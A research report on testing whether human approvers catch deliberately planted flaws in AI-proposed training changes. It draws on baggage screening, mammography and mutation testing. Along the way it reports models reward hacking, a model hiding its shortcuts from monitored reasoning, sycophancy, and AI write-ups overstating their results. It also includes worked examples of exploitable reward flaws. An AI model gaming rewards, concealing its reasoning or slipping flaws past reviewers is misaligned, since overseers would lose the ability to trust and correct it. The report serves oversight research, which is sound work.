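# Seeded-flaw tests of human approval for AI-designed training changes

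## What a seeded-flaw test is and what approval of an AI's training change involves

A seeded-flaw test measures how well people catch defects. Testers mix proposals containing known, deliberately placed defects into the flow of real ones, then count how many of the defective proposals the people checking them reject. Airports test baggage screeners this way, and radiology departments and software researchers have used versions of the method to learn whether their own checking works. The test could also be used in AI laboratories, where AI systems now propose changes to how new models learn and people decide whether to approve them. A training change is a proposed change of this kind, whether to a model's data, reward, code, settings or evaluation, and the approver is the person who must consent to it.

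Suppose a laboratory is using reinforcement learning to train a language model to repair faulty software. The model attempts many repairs, a piece of code called the reward function scores each one, and the training process adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The reward function runs two sets of software tests on each repair, one that the model can see and one that it cannot. An AI agent proposes dropping the hidden set to halve the scoring time. An engineer opens the proposal, sees that the automated checks have passed, and approves it after forty seconds. But the hidden tests protected against repairs that handle only the visible cases, and without them the model can earn full marks while leaving the software broken.

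The laboratory's log now records the engineer's name, the time and the version of the code, so an auditor can prove that the engineer clicked to approve the change. But the entry would look the same whether the engineer had weighed the loss of the hidden tests and accepted it, or had read the word "faster" and approved the change without considering the loss.

### What an approval can prove

The difference matters because prominent scientists have made human approval a condition of AI self-improvement. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together researchers from China and the West, met in Beijing in March 2024. The Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the resulting statement, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules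 out any AI that could copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers an AI that creates new systems of similar or greater ability, which includes work on a successor model. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who should demonstrate that they will not cross the line, for instance through rigorous empirical evaluations. It does not define approval, and a year later *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) still describes the criteria for meaningful human approval as unclear.

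The engineer's click would satisfy the approval half of that sentence, read literally. Whether it serves the purpose depends on three separate questions: whether approval occurred, whether the approver understood the change, and whether the approver would have rejected a bad one.

A well-kept log is enough to establish whether someone approved a change, but whether they understood it has to be checked separately. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approving AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless, and propose that auditors question the responsible people directly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI output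 for errors.

A seeded-flaw test addresses that element of control by measuring whether approvers reject bad changes. Ordinary records are a poor guide to this. Suppose the engineer has approved 97 of the last 100 training changes. If 97 of the 100 were sound, this may be excellent work, but if only 85 were sound, at least 12 flawed changes went through. The approval rate is the same either way, so nobody can tell which happened without knowing how many proposals were flawed. One gap in current data that Chan and colleagues list is how often human review misses errors introduced by AI. By planting flaws, testers know how many there are to catch in at least some of the proposals.

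An approver's decision also may not reflect how well they understand the change. An engineer might be able to explain the reward function line by line and still approve a change that damages it, because the agent's previous forty proposals were fine and this one looked like them. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Conversely, an approver who doesn't know what the hidden tests were for might reject the proposal because the project is short of staff that week. That decision would be right, but it wouldn't be evidence that the approver had checked the proposal.

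### The path of a training change

Procedures differ between laboratories, but a training change that needs consent will probably pass through four stages: a proposal, automated checks, a human decision and a training run. The proposal comes out of a longer process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers designing an improvement, writing evaluations to judge it, building the infrastructure to test it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behavior, and integrating the ideas that work into a core training run. AI agents can now do parts of this work.

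The approver therefore usually receives the change itself, a written summary of what it does and why, and perhaps the results of a small trial run. Testers could plant a flaw in any of these. They might alter the reward code, as in the example, or leave the code alone and include a chart that compares the new reward function against the wrong baseline. They could also make the summary disagree with the code. Approvers who read only the summary could not catch that flaw, so including it could help show whether most approvers work that way.

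Next come automated checks. Software tests run on the change, and another AI system may read it. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That figure covers only bugs that caused incidents, and it measures the automated reviewer's performance, not the engineers'. In a seeded-flaw test, the testers know every defect they planted, including any that nobody notices.

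Testers must choose whether to plant the flaw before or after the automated checks. Planting it before the checks tests the whole chain, but some flaws will never reach a person. To test the approver alone, testers can plant it afterwards, using a flaw that could plausibly have passed the checks. The two designs give different detection rates. If testers plant 20 flaws before the checks, the software stops 8, and the approvers reject 6 of the remaining 12, the chain has stopped 14 of 20, or 70%, but the approvers have stopped only half of what they saw. A laboratory that published only the 70% figure would be crediting its approvers with flaws the software caught.

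When the human approver decides on the proposal, testers add nothing and record whether they approve it, reject it, or send it back with a comment. The comment matters as much as the decision because it is the main evidence of whether the approver found the planted flaw or objected to something else.

No seeded flaw may reach the training run. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws which pass from research work into a trained model are expensive to fix, because the laboratory has to retrain, and may not be detectable. In the example, restoring the hidden tests a month later would repair the reward function but would not undo what the model had learned in the meantime. The testers must therefore remove every seeded flaw after the approver decides and before the change can take effect, a step called withdrawal.

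### How much of the work AI does, and how much people still steer

Testing approvers makes sense only where people still decide whether to make a training change, and it becomes more pressing as AI proposes more of the changes. The laboratories' own reports from 2026 suggest that people still decide and that AI is proposing more, although each laboratory reports something different.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out to track how much of the company's research and development AI performs and how well people oversee the agents. Its headline result was that Claude "leads" 26% of that work, which Campbell (2026) reported for the technology site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the figure dates from August 2026 and rests on a scale of automation from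 the research group Epoch AI. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request and the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". The definition therefore requires the human to approve the outputs but, as Bodkin and colleagues observe, not to understand them.

OpenAI measured effort instead, reporting that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a minimal fraction of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still decide what to research, which results to follow up, and whether to scale up, halt or release a system.

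Google DeepMind gave the most conservative account. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and said that humans remain involved even as some components become automated. But in an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design and train their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible, since AI can matter a great deal to particular gains without speeding up the whole process, or the situation may have changed in the weeks between them.

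These reports use different measures (a share of tasks, a ratio of working days and a finding stated in words), so they cannot show which laboratory has automated the most. Outsiders also have limited ability to verify them. METR, an independent evaluator, had high-level access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

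More basically, none of these figures measures how often an approver stops a bad proposal. The closest is the intervention rate, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not distinguish people who understood the code from people who only saw that the output was wrong. It also omits cases where someone should have intervened and did not.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. The company cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a much better measure of how much there is to review. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also examined leading open-source AI projects and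 found that output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. This could mean that the code was cleaner or that people were reading less of it, and the comment counts alone don't show which.

### The basic measures

To score a seeded-flaw test, testers need sound proposals as well as flawed ones. A control proposal is a sound proposal that testers match to a flawed one in length, subject and apparent risk. In the reward-function example, a suitable control might drop a set of tests that duplicates another set. This would also speed up scoring, but it would do no harm. Each decision then has one of four outcomes.

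| | Approver rejects or flags the proposal | Approver lets the proposal through |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal with a seeded flaw** | Catch, if the approver identifies the planted defect | Miss |
| **Control proposal** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The catch rate is the share of seeded flaws that approvers reject or flag for the right reason. Researchers who study airports or vision call this the hit rate. A rejection for an unrelated reason does not count as a catch, even though it keeps the flaw out. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that approvers wrongly reject or flag as defective. Testers measure it with control proposals because ordinary proposals may contain real flaws that nobody has found. The seeding rate is the share of all reviewed proposals that contain seeded flaws.

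In a hypothetical example, approvers review 500 training changes over three months, including 20 with seeded flaws and 20 controls. The seeding rate is 20 out of 500, or 4%. The approvers reject 16 of the changes with seeded flaws, but 2 of them for reasons unrelated to the flaw, so the catch rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. They also reject 3 of the 20 controls as defective, so the false-alarm rate is 15%.

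A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. An approver who objected to every proposal and attached a long list of possible defects might catch nearly all the seeded flaws, but would also halt research. If the approvers in the example had also flagged 70% of the controls, their catch rate would be no evidence that they could tell a flawed change from a sound one.

### Existing versions of the test

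Airports have automated much of this with threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts stored images of weapons or bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags while a screener is working. It records whether the screener flags the bag, then reveals that the threat was artificial. Nobody has to retrieve the weapon afterwards because it exists only on the screen. In a covert test, inspectors carry mock weapons through a checkpoint and have to retrieve them. A seeded flaw in a training change is more like a mock weapon, because testers have to remove it afterwards to keep it from doing real damage.

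The nearest thing to an official endorsement of seeded-flaw tests for human review of AI comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit for organizations that use AI, sets out how they can make sure that people's checks on AI decisions are meaningful. The ICO expects organizations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons, and to give reviewers training, independence and a manageable caseload. It lists "mystery shopping" only as an option to consider. The term comes from retail, where a company sends someone to pose as a customer and see how the staff behave.

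The ICO describes this option as exercises "where deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI", which is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means that reviewers receive the misleading information only after they disagree, which would test whether they hold to a sound judgment under pressure. The ICO may instead have meant that organizations should give reviewers misleading material that a careful person would dispute and see whether they dispute it, which would effectively be a seeded-flaw test. The ICO is addressing decisions about individuals under data protection law, such as those a person has a right not to leave entirely to a machine, and does not discuss training changes. It also sets no pass mark or sample size for the mystery-shopping exercise, although it expects organizations to document both when they test an AI system for accuracy and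 bias.

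## Writing the flawed proposals

To seed a flaw, testers choose a type of mistake, such as test data leaking into training data, and write an instance of it into an otherwise plausible proposal. Experts who did not help write the proposal then confirm that the mistake is a flaw and that a careful reader could find it from the material approvers will see. The testers grade how hard the flaw is to find and write a matching control proposal.

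Skipping any of this distorts the score. If specialists would dispute a flaw, or nobody could find it without a document the approver never received, an approver who lets it through has not made a clear mistake, but the testers will record a miss. If the flawed proposals look different from real ones, approvers may catch them by recognizing that they are being tested.

### Taking flaw classes from documented mistakes

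Testers who invent flaws will probably plant the kinds they find easiest to imagine. Published accounts of training errors are a better starting point, because competent people made those mistakes.

One of the most useful examples comes from a Google training run that Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal that a model is taking a shortcut (earning a high score without doing the task properly). In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

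The model wrote about its shortcuts less often, but it apparently did not take fewer of them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while solution features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

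Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. A single small run and one comparison can't establish how large the effect would be in other models, but Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

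This mistake would make a good seeded flaw because its effects look like success. An engineer who tracked mentions of shortcuts would have seen them fall by more than half. In the code, the whole error might be a single argument that passes the penalty the full transcript instead of the final answer.

OpenAI disclosed a different kind of reward error in May 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had withdrawn a GPT-4o update within days of release because the model had begun flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. One of the changes in the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had looked good in OpenAI's evaluations and in trials with a small group of users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had reported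 that the model's behavior felt slightly off. Someone writing a flawed proposal could follow this case by proposing a reasonable new reward that dilutes an existing one and attaching favorable results.

Other flaws belong in the written summary. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both write-ups overstated the results. Testers can reproduce this overstatement by leaving the code sound and changing the claim, for instance by reporting the best of five trial runs as typical.

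Flaws of research judgment are harder to plant. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most evaluations of AI researchers use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers is a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge other approaches to it harshly. Still, the study suggests a class of flaw that automated checks won't catch, in which the code runs correctly but the experiment doesn't support the conclusion.

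Some training changes with documented, surprising effects would make poor seeded flaws. One example is adding a KL penalty, a common setting that keeps a model from drifting too far from its starting version. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment with openly available models in which adding this penalty led the model to take shortcuts while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. But the same experiment showed more misaligned behavior of other kinds without the penalty, so an approver could defend either including it or leaving it out.

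### Three example proposals

The hypothetical examples below use the laboratory from the opening of this report, which is training a model to repair faulty software. Each proposal would reach the approver in the usual template, with a summary, a diff (a line-by-line record of the code changes) and the results of a trial run. Testers should get those results by running the flawed version in isolation, and then delete the trained model. Invented results might not match the code, which would give approvers a second flaw to find.

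The easiest example contains a wrong sign. The summary reads:

> Repairs have been getting longer without getting better. This change subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every line a repair edits, so that the model learns to choose the smaller of two working repairs.

The new line in the diff is:

`reward = share_of_tests_passed + 0.01 * lines_changed`

The plus sign turns the penalty into a bonus. A repair that passes every test by changing 5 lines scores 1.05, while one that passes only 70% of the tests but changes 40 lines scores 1.10. The approver can see the problem from the summary and this line alone. A mistake in units, such as passing a time limit of 30 seconds to a function that takes milliseconds, would be about as easy to find. The control is the same proposal with a minus sign, and it has to go to a different approver because anyone who saw both versions would notice the difference.

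In a harder example, test data has leaked into the training data:

> This change adds 12,000 repaired bugs from public code repositories to the training data. We removed every file that also appears in our evaluation set. In a trial run, the score on the 400-bug evaluation rose from 61% to 68%.

The script that removes duplicates only catches identical files, and an earlier step had reformatted the new data, so copies of 72 evaluation bugs remained with different spacing. If the model previously solved about 44 of those bugs (61%) and can now recall the answers to all 72, it gains 28 correct answers. Those are 7% of the evaluation and account for the whole improvement. The approver has the script, the formatting step and the lists of repositories that both datasets came from, but must combine them to find the overlap. For the control, testers could use repositories that share nothing with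 the evaluation set.

The hardest example has no error in the code and no false statement in the summary:

> About 4% of test runs crash or time out because of faults in our machines, which makes the reward noisy. This change scores each repair only on the tests that finish. In a trial run, the reward varied less between attempts and the quality of repairs did not change.

The approver can see the flaw only by asking what behavior the new rule rewards. Suppose a repair passes eight tests out of ten, which scores 0.8 under the old rule. If the model alters the program so that the two tests it fails never finish, the new rule ignores them and the repair scores 1.0. The trial run was too short for the model to discover this, so its results are reassuring and accurate. A suitable control would ignore a test only when the laboratory's records show that the machine was down for maintenance, which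 the model cannot cause.

Testers should decide what will count as a catch before anyone reviews the proposals. For these examples, the rule might sort comments as follows.

| Proposal | Comment that counts as a catch | Comment that does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for long repairs | "This gives longer repairs a higher score." | "0.01 per line is too strong." |
| Extra training data | "Reformatted copies of evaluation bugs will get past this filter." | "We have enough data already." |
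| Ignoring unfinished tests | "The model can gain by making a hard test hang." | "We should fix the machines instead." |

Some comments will fall between a catch and a miss. An approver who wrote "a seven-point gain looks too good, please investigate" about the extra data has noticed something real and might well have stopped the leak. But the same comment would fit any proposal with a large gain, including a sound one. Testers could record it as a suspicion and leave it out of the catch rate, as long as they apply the same rule to every approver.

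### Confirming that the flaw is real and findable

The people who write a flaw know where it is, so they are poor judges of whether it is clear or even whether it is really an error. Researchers who build datasets of annotated errors have had to solve the same problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected correct and flawed solutions to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. They wanted to test whether reviewers find the actual error in a flawed solution or merely reject the solution.

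The extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), describes how its flawed solutions were made. For the science questions, an AI model drafted explanations that argued for wrong answers. Twenty specialists, 17 of whom had completed a relevant PhD, modified 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 unchanged. The researchers asked the specialists for errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert who had time to search the internet. Each explanation also needed one clear first error that other experts would ideally agree on.

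The same division of labor would suit training changes. An AI agent can draft the proposal, so it will resemble the agents' real ones, and an engineer can then refine the flaw. The requirement for a clear first error matters too, because a proposal with several interacting defects is hard to score.

A computer can sometimes confirm the flaw. For the programming questions, the researchers had a model insert a subtle bug into a correct program and kept only the versions that failed the original software tests. They checked the mathematics set by hand, and four of the corrupted solutions still reached the right answer. A flaw seeded in a training proposal could likewise be harmless, for instance if the leaked bugs belonged to an evaluation the laboratory no longer used.

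Where no such test exists, testers have to rely on agreement between experts. In a collection of AI-written arguments about surgery, law and Lojban, at least two reviewers examined each sentence. For surgery, the researchers labeled a sentence flawed if both reviewers found a serious problem, correct if neither did, and ambiguous if only one did. Of the 2,383 surgery sentences, 479 were ambiguous, or about one in five. In a separate set of 319 medical exam questions, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer on 97, which the researchers marked as unreliable. A laboratory should therefore expect to discard a fair number of its planned flaws at this stage.

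Expectations can also sway the experts. Partway through the medical work, the researchers told the clinicians that the AI model usually got these questions wrong. The clinician who reviewed the whole set agreed with the model 69% of the time before hearing this and 58% afterwards. The other clinicians, who had divided the set among them, agreed with the model about as often as before. To guard against this effect, testers could give their confirming experts an unlabelled mixture of flawed and control proposals. If some experts find the planted flaw, approvers have enough evidence to find it. The testers can then reveal the flaw and ask all the experts whether it would do harm.

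The results also support counting only the rejections that identify the right defect. Recchia and colleagues gave human experts arguments about whether a program worked, and the experts named the error in 60% of the flawed arguments. That figure fell to 26% when the argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The researchers suggest that some of these errors were inherently ambiguous, since even skilled programmers often disagreed about them. The flaw in the timeout proposal could also be ambiguous, because the code matches its summary. Testers should write down several acceptable descriptions of such a flaw in advance, including some that name the remedy instead of the cause.

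### Why difficulty depends on what the approver knows

The three examples get harder because the approver has to work out more for themselves. To catch the wrong sign, they only have to compare one sentence with one line of code, but to catch the leak they have to check several documents. To see the danger in ignoring unfinished tests, they have to imagine how a model would exploit the rule. Testers can provisionally grade each flaw by how much the approver has to work out, then check the grades by giving the flaws to a few engineers who will not take part in the test. A flaw is easy if almost everyone finds it, and if nobody does, testers should set it aside until an expert can show how the evidence leads to it.

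The mix of grades largely determines the result. *FindTheFlaws* includes 325 flawed programs, all chosen because the AI model GPT-4 had failed to spot the bug. Such a set is a demanding benchmark, but its catch rate would understate how well approvers catch ordinary mistakes. A laboratory could just as easily inflate its approvers' catch rate by dropping the flaws that proved hard. Testers should settle the mix before the test begins and report the catch rate for each grade.

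Grading also has to allow for differences in background knowledge, which can make the same flaw obvious to one person and invisible to another. Zietsman (2026) showed this on a small scale by planting bugs in short computer programs and having AI models review every program five times each. In one experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as counting one item too many, and Claude found all of them every time. In another, the programs broke conventions of particular professions. One program estimated interest rates with a method that bond markets do not use. Claude missed this in all five reviews, each time raising a concern about the order of the data instead and declaring the program correct.

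A third experiment used four AI reviewers and more obscure conventions. One program swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap in all five reviews, while the other three models never did. Claude confidently described the swapped figures as the official rule. Another program accepted a medical code for an injury's external cause as the main diagnosis, which the coding guidelines forbid. None of the four models caught that in any review. More careful reading would not have helped, because nothing in the program's code indicated that it was wrong.

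These experiments used five programs each, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test a hypothesis, so one cannot predict from the counts how often people would miss such flaws. The reviewers also could not ask a colleague, as an engineer can. But AI laboratories have unwritten conventions too. For example, one team might reserve a set of problems for a final evaluation, and an approver from another team would have no reason to object to a proposal to train on them.

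Testers can separate ignorance from inattention by writing two versions of such a proposal, one that states the convention and one that omits it, and giving them to different approvers. If approvers caught 80% of the flaws with the convention stated and 20% without it, the laboratory would gain more from better documentation than from telling people to concentrate. Only the version that states the convention should count toward the main catch rate, because approvers must be able to find the flaw from the material they receive.

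Small clues can make a flaw too easy to find. Zietsman had to rewrite the descriptions inside the programs because the originals stated the convention, so the reviewer could compare them with the code. In the third experiment, a program contained an unused line that hinted at the bug. Amazon's reviewer caught that bug in all five reviews, but in only two of five after Zietsman removed the line. Gemini once opened the specification files before answering. Human approvers could find similar clues in an unfamiliar author name, an odd file date or a missing discussion history.

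### Whether artificial flaws stand in for real ones

About a third of TIP images look unrealistic, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), even though airports have used TIP for years. A research proposal is much harder to imitate than an X-ray image of a bag. If a weapon appears to pass through the side of a suitcase, a screener may be responding to the software's mistake rather than the weapon, which would inflate the hit rate. An unnatural image could also lower the hit rate by hiding the features that screeners have learned to look for.

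Testers could check whether planted proposals are recognizable by mixing them with ordinary ones and asking engineers, who know that some are planted, to pick them out from style and formatting alone. If the engineers do better than chance, the planted proposals need rewriting.

A proposal can look authentic and still contain an unrepresentative flaw. Software researchers have studied this problem the most, because they often judge a set of software tests by how many artificial faults it detects. A tool makes small changes to a working program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and researchers count how many of the altered programs fail the tests. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014) compared such faults with 357 real ones from five open-source programs. Sets of tests that detected more artificial faults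 also tended to detect more real ones, even after accounting for how much of the program each set ran. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed them also exposed artificial faults of the common types.

Papadakis and colleagues (2018) challenged the strength of this relationship in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* Larger sets of tests detect more faults of every kind, so size alone could produce a correlation. Among sets of equal size, detection of artificial faults correlated only weakly with detection of real ones, which made it a poor predictor. Choosing the sets that detected the most artificial faults still significantly improved the detection of real faults.

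Both studies concern software tests, and human approvers may behave differently. The time an approver spends is probably the closest counterpart to the size of a test set. People who spend an hour on each proposal will presumably catch more seeded flaws and more real ones than people who spend a minute, which could make the seeded flaws look more representative than they are. A laboratory that wants to know whether its seeded flaws resemble real ones should therefore compare approvers who spent similar amounts of time. A catch rate of 70% on seeded flaws also doesn't justify a claim that approvers stop 70% of real ones. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge of their own data that seeding flaws is always somewhat artificial and that real errors may be distributed differently.

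A laboratory can reduce the difference by reusing its own mistakes. If engineers once corrected a fault in the reward code, testers can put it into a new proposal, changing enough details that nobody recognizes it. These recovered faults are real, but somebody eventually noticed them, so they may be easier to find than those still in the system. Testers should record whether each seeded flaw came from a real incident or was invented. If approvers catch many more of the invented flaws than of the recovered ones at the same grade of difficulty, the invented flaws are probably too easy.

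## Deciding how often to plant a flaw

Testers who plant only a few flaws can't precisely estimate how often approvers catch them. But planting many makes flawed proposals more common than usual, and approvers who keep finding flaws may start to look harder for them. The test would then measure how approvers check when they expect flaws, rather than how they usually check.

How much this matters depends on how many real proposals are flawed. In the earlier example, approvers review 500 training changes in three months, including 20 with seeded flaws and 20 controls. If 1% of the other 460 are flawed, approvers would see about 5 flawed changes without the test and 25 with it, or 5% of everything they review. If 15% are flawed, the test raises the share only from 15% to 18%. The distortion is therefore worst at laboratories whose AI systems rarely propose flawed changes.

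### How often people miss rare targets

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which also lists later demonstrations with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. In older research on vigilance, signals vanished before a distracted observer could notice them, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In the newer experiments, the image usually stays on screen until the person moves on, as a proposal does.

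One of these experiments was very close to a seeded-flaw test. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms with fictitious names into the routine work of 14 breast radiologists at a large hospital. Fifty showed a cancer, and the other 50 came from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Each mammogram went to one radiologist. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which the researchers considered too small an increase to affect the results. No radiologist reported recognizing a planted case.

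The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study. With cancer in half the cases, they missed only 12%. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other 8, so all 15 were visible. The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the laboratory, on 27% of the normal mammograms compared with 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance.

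The two phases differed in setting as well as prevalence. The researchers wanted to vary only prevalence, but a clinic list half full of cancers would have alerted the radiologists at once, and a laboratory session with realistic prevalence would have required thousands of normal cases. They argue that people should, if anything, try harder when a patient's health seems to depend on it. But people may also try harder when they know researchers are scoring them, so prevalence may not account for the whole gap.

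The study also shows that a low seeding rate yields little data. After nine months, each radiologist had read about eight planted cases on average, perhaps four of which contained cancer. That was enough to estimate a miss rate for the group but not for any one person.

### Why rare targets get through

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the leading account, in which people who expect few targets demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. The demand for more evidence explains why false alarms tend to fall as misses rise.

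Such a standard can be reasonable. Suppose that an odd pattern in the trial results is five times as common in flawed proposals as in sound ones. If half of all proposals are flawed, a proposal that shows the pattern has an 83% chance of being flawed. If only 1% are flawed, the chance is about 5%, and an approver might sensibly let the proposal through. Evans and colleagues likewise think it wise in most of life to be slow to conclude that a rare event has occurred, but not necessarily in cancer screening, where a miss can do much more harm than a false alarm. The same may be true of training changes that are hard to undo.

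*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. In the study, 60 people searched for a T among L shapes, with a target on either 10% or 50% of screens. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when targets were rare, but in most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the difference. The researchers still think rarity probably has some direct effect, because their statistical models were hard to tell apart and two decades of other research suggest that it does. If inattention is the main cause, shorter review sessions might help approvers as much as extra flaws would.

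Researchers also disagree about the role of feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells. Rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they were told after each answer whether they had been right. In some tasks where people classified items one at a time without feedback, the effect reversed, and people included more borderline cases in a category as it became rarer. But Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found that people missed more targets when targets were rare, so feedback can't be the whole explanation.

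If approvers block a sound proposal, the team that wanted it will probably complain the same day, but they may never hear about a flaw they let through. This lopsided feedback would tend to make them more reluctant to object, even if flaws were fairly common.

All of these experiments used pictures, and most asked for a decision within seconds, whereas an approver may spend half an hour on a proposal and handle only a few a day. The stricter standard of evidence should carry over to written proposals, because it comes from expectations about how common flaws are, not from eyesight. Approvers could plausibly stop early too, for instance by reading the summary and skipping the code. But a proposal gives them arguments to follow and results to question, which might hold their attention better than a screen of letters. The size of the effect in mammography is therefore a reason to keep seeding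 rates low, but not a basis for correcting an approver's catch rate by a fixed amount.

### How frequent planting changes what people find

If people miss targets because they are rare, planting more should reduce the misses. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one improved the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In that one, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of bags, 2% of which contained a target, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 images. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and people learned whether they had found it. They then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones, but raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the effect of such a burst fades within a few dozen images.

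In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the planted targets through the task instead. In one experiment, 81 students searched screens of letter-like shapes for a T or an O, each of which appeared on 10% of the ordinary screens. Adding 50 screens that always contained a target to 150 ordinary ones raised the share of targets students found on the ordinary screens from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 2%. Even students who received no feedback got better at finding the letter that the researchers had planted more often.

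In another experiment, with 67 students, the planted screens contained only one of the two targets. The students became better at finding that target but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that students looked sooner at shapes resembling the target planted most often, but did not examine more shapes overall.

If the same happened with training changes, a laboratory that planted many proposals with leaked test data might teach its approvers to look for leaks while they went on missing errors in reward functions. Its catch rate would rise because the tests would use the kind of flaw the approvers had practiced finding. Simple shapes are very different from research proposals, and Becker and colleagues suggest that planting varied targets might help people find a whole category. Even so, testers who plant flaws often should cover every class of flaw that worries them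 and report the results for each class separately.

Chen and Howe had less success with planted targets. They compared two ways of screening images in which 4% contained a target. In one, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person read each image, and extra images containing targets raised the overall share to 44%. Chen and Howe told the readers about the extra images and gave feedback on them. Hits and false alarms both rose, and they found no convincing evidence that readers had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. In the experiment with letters, the average time to declare an image clear rose from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds.

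### What it costs to keep people checking

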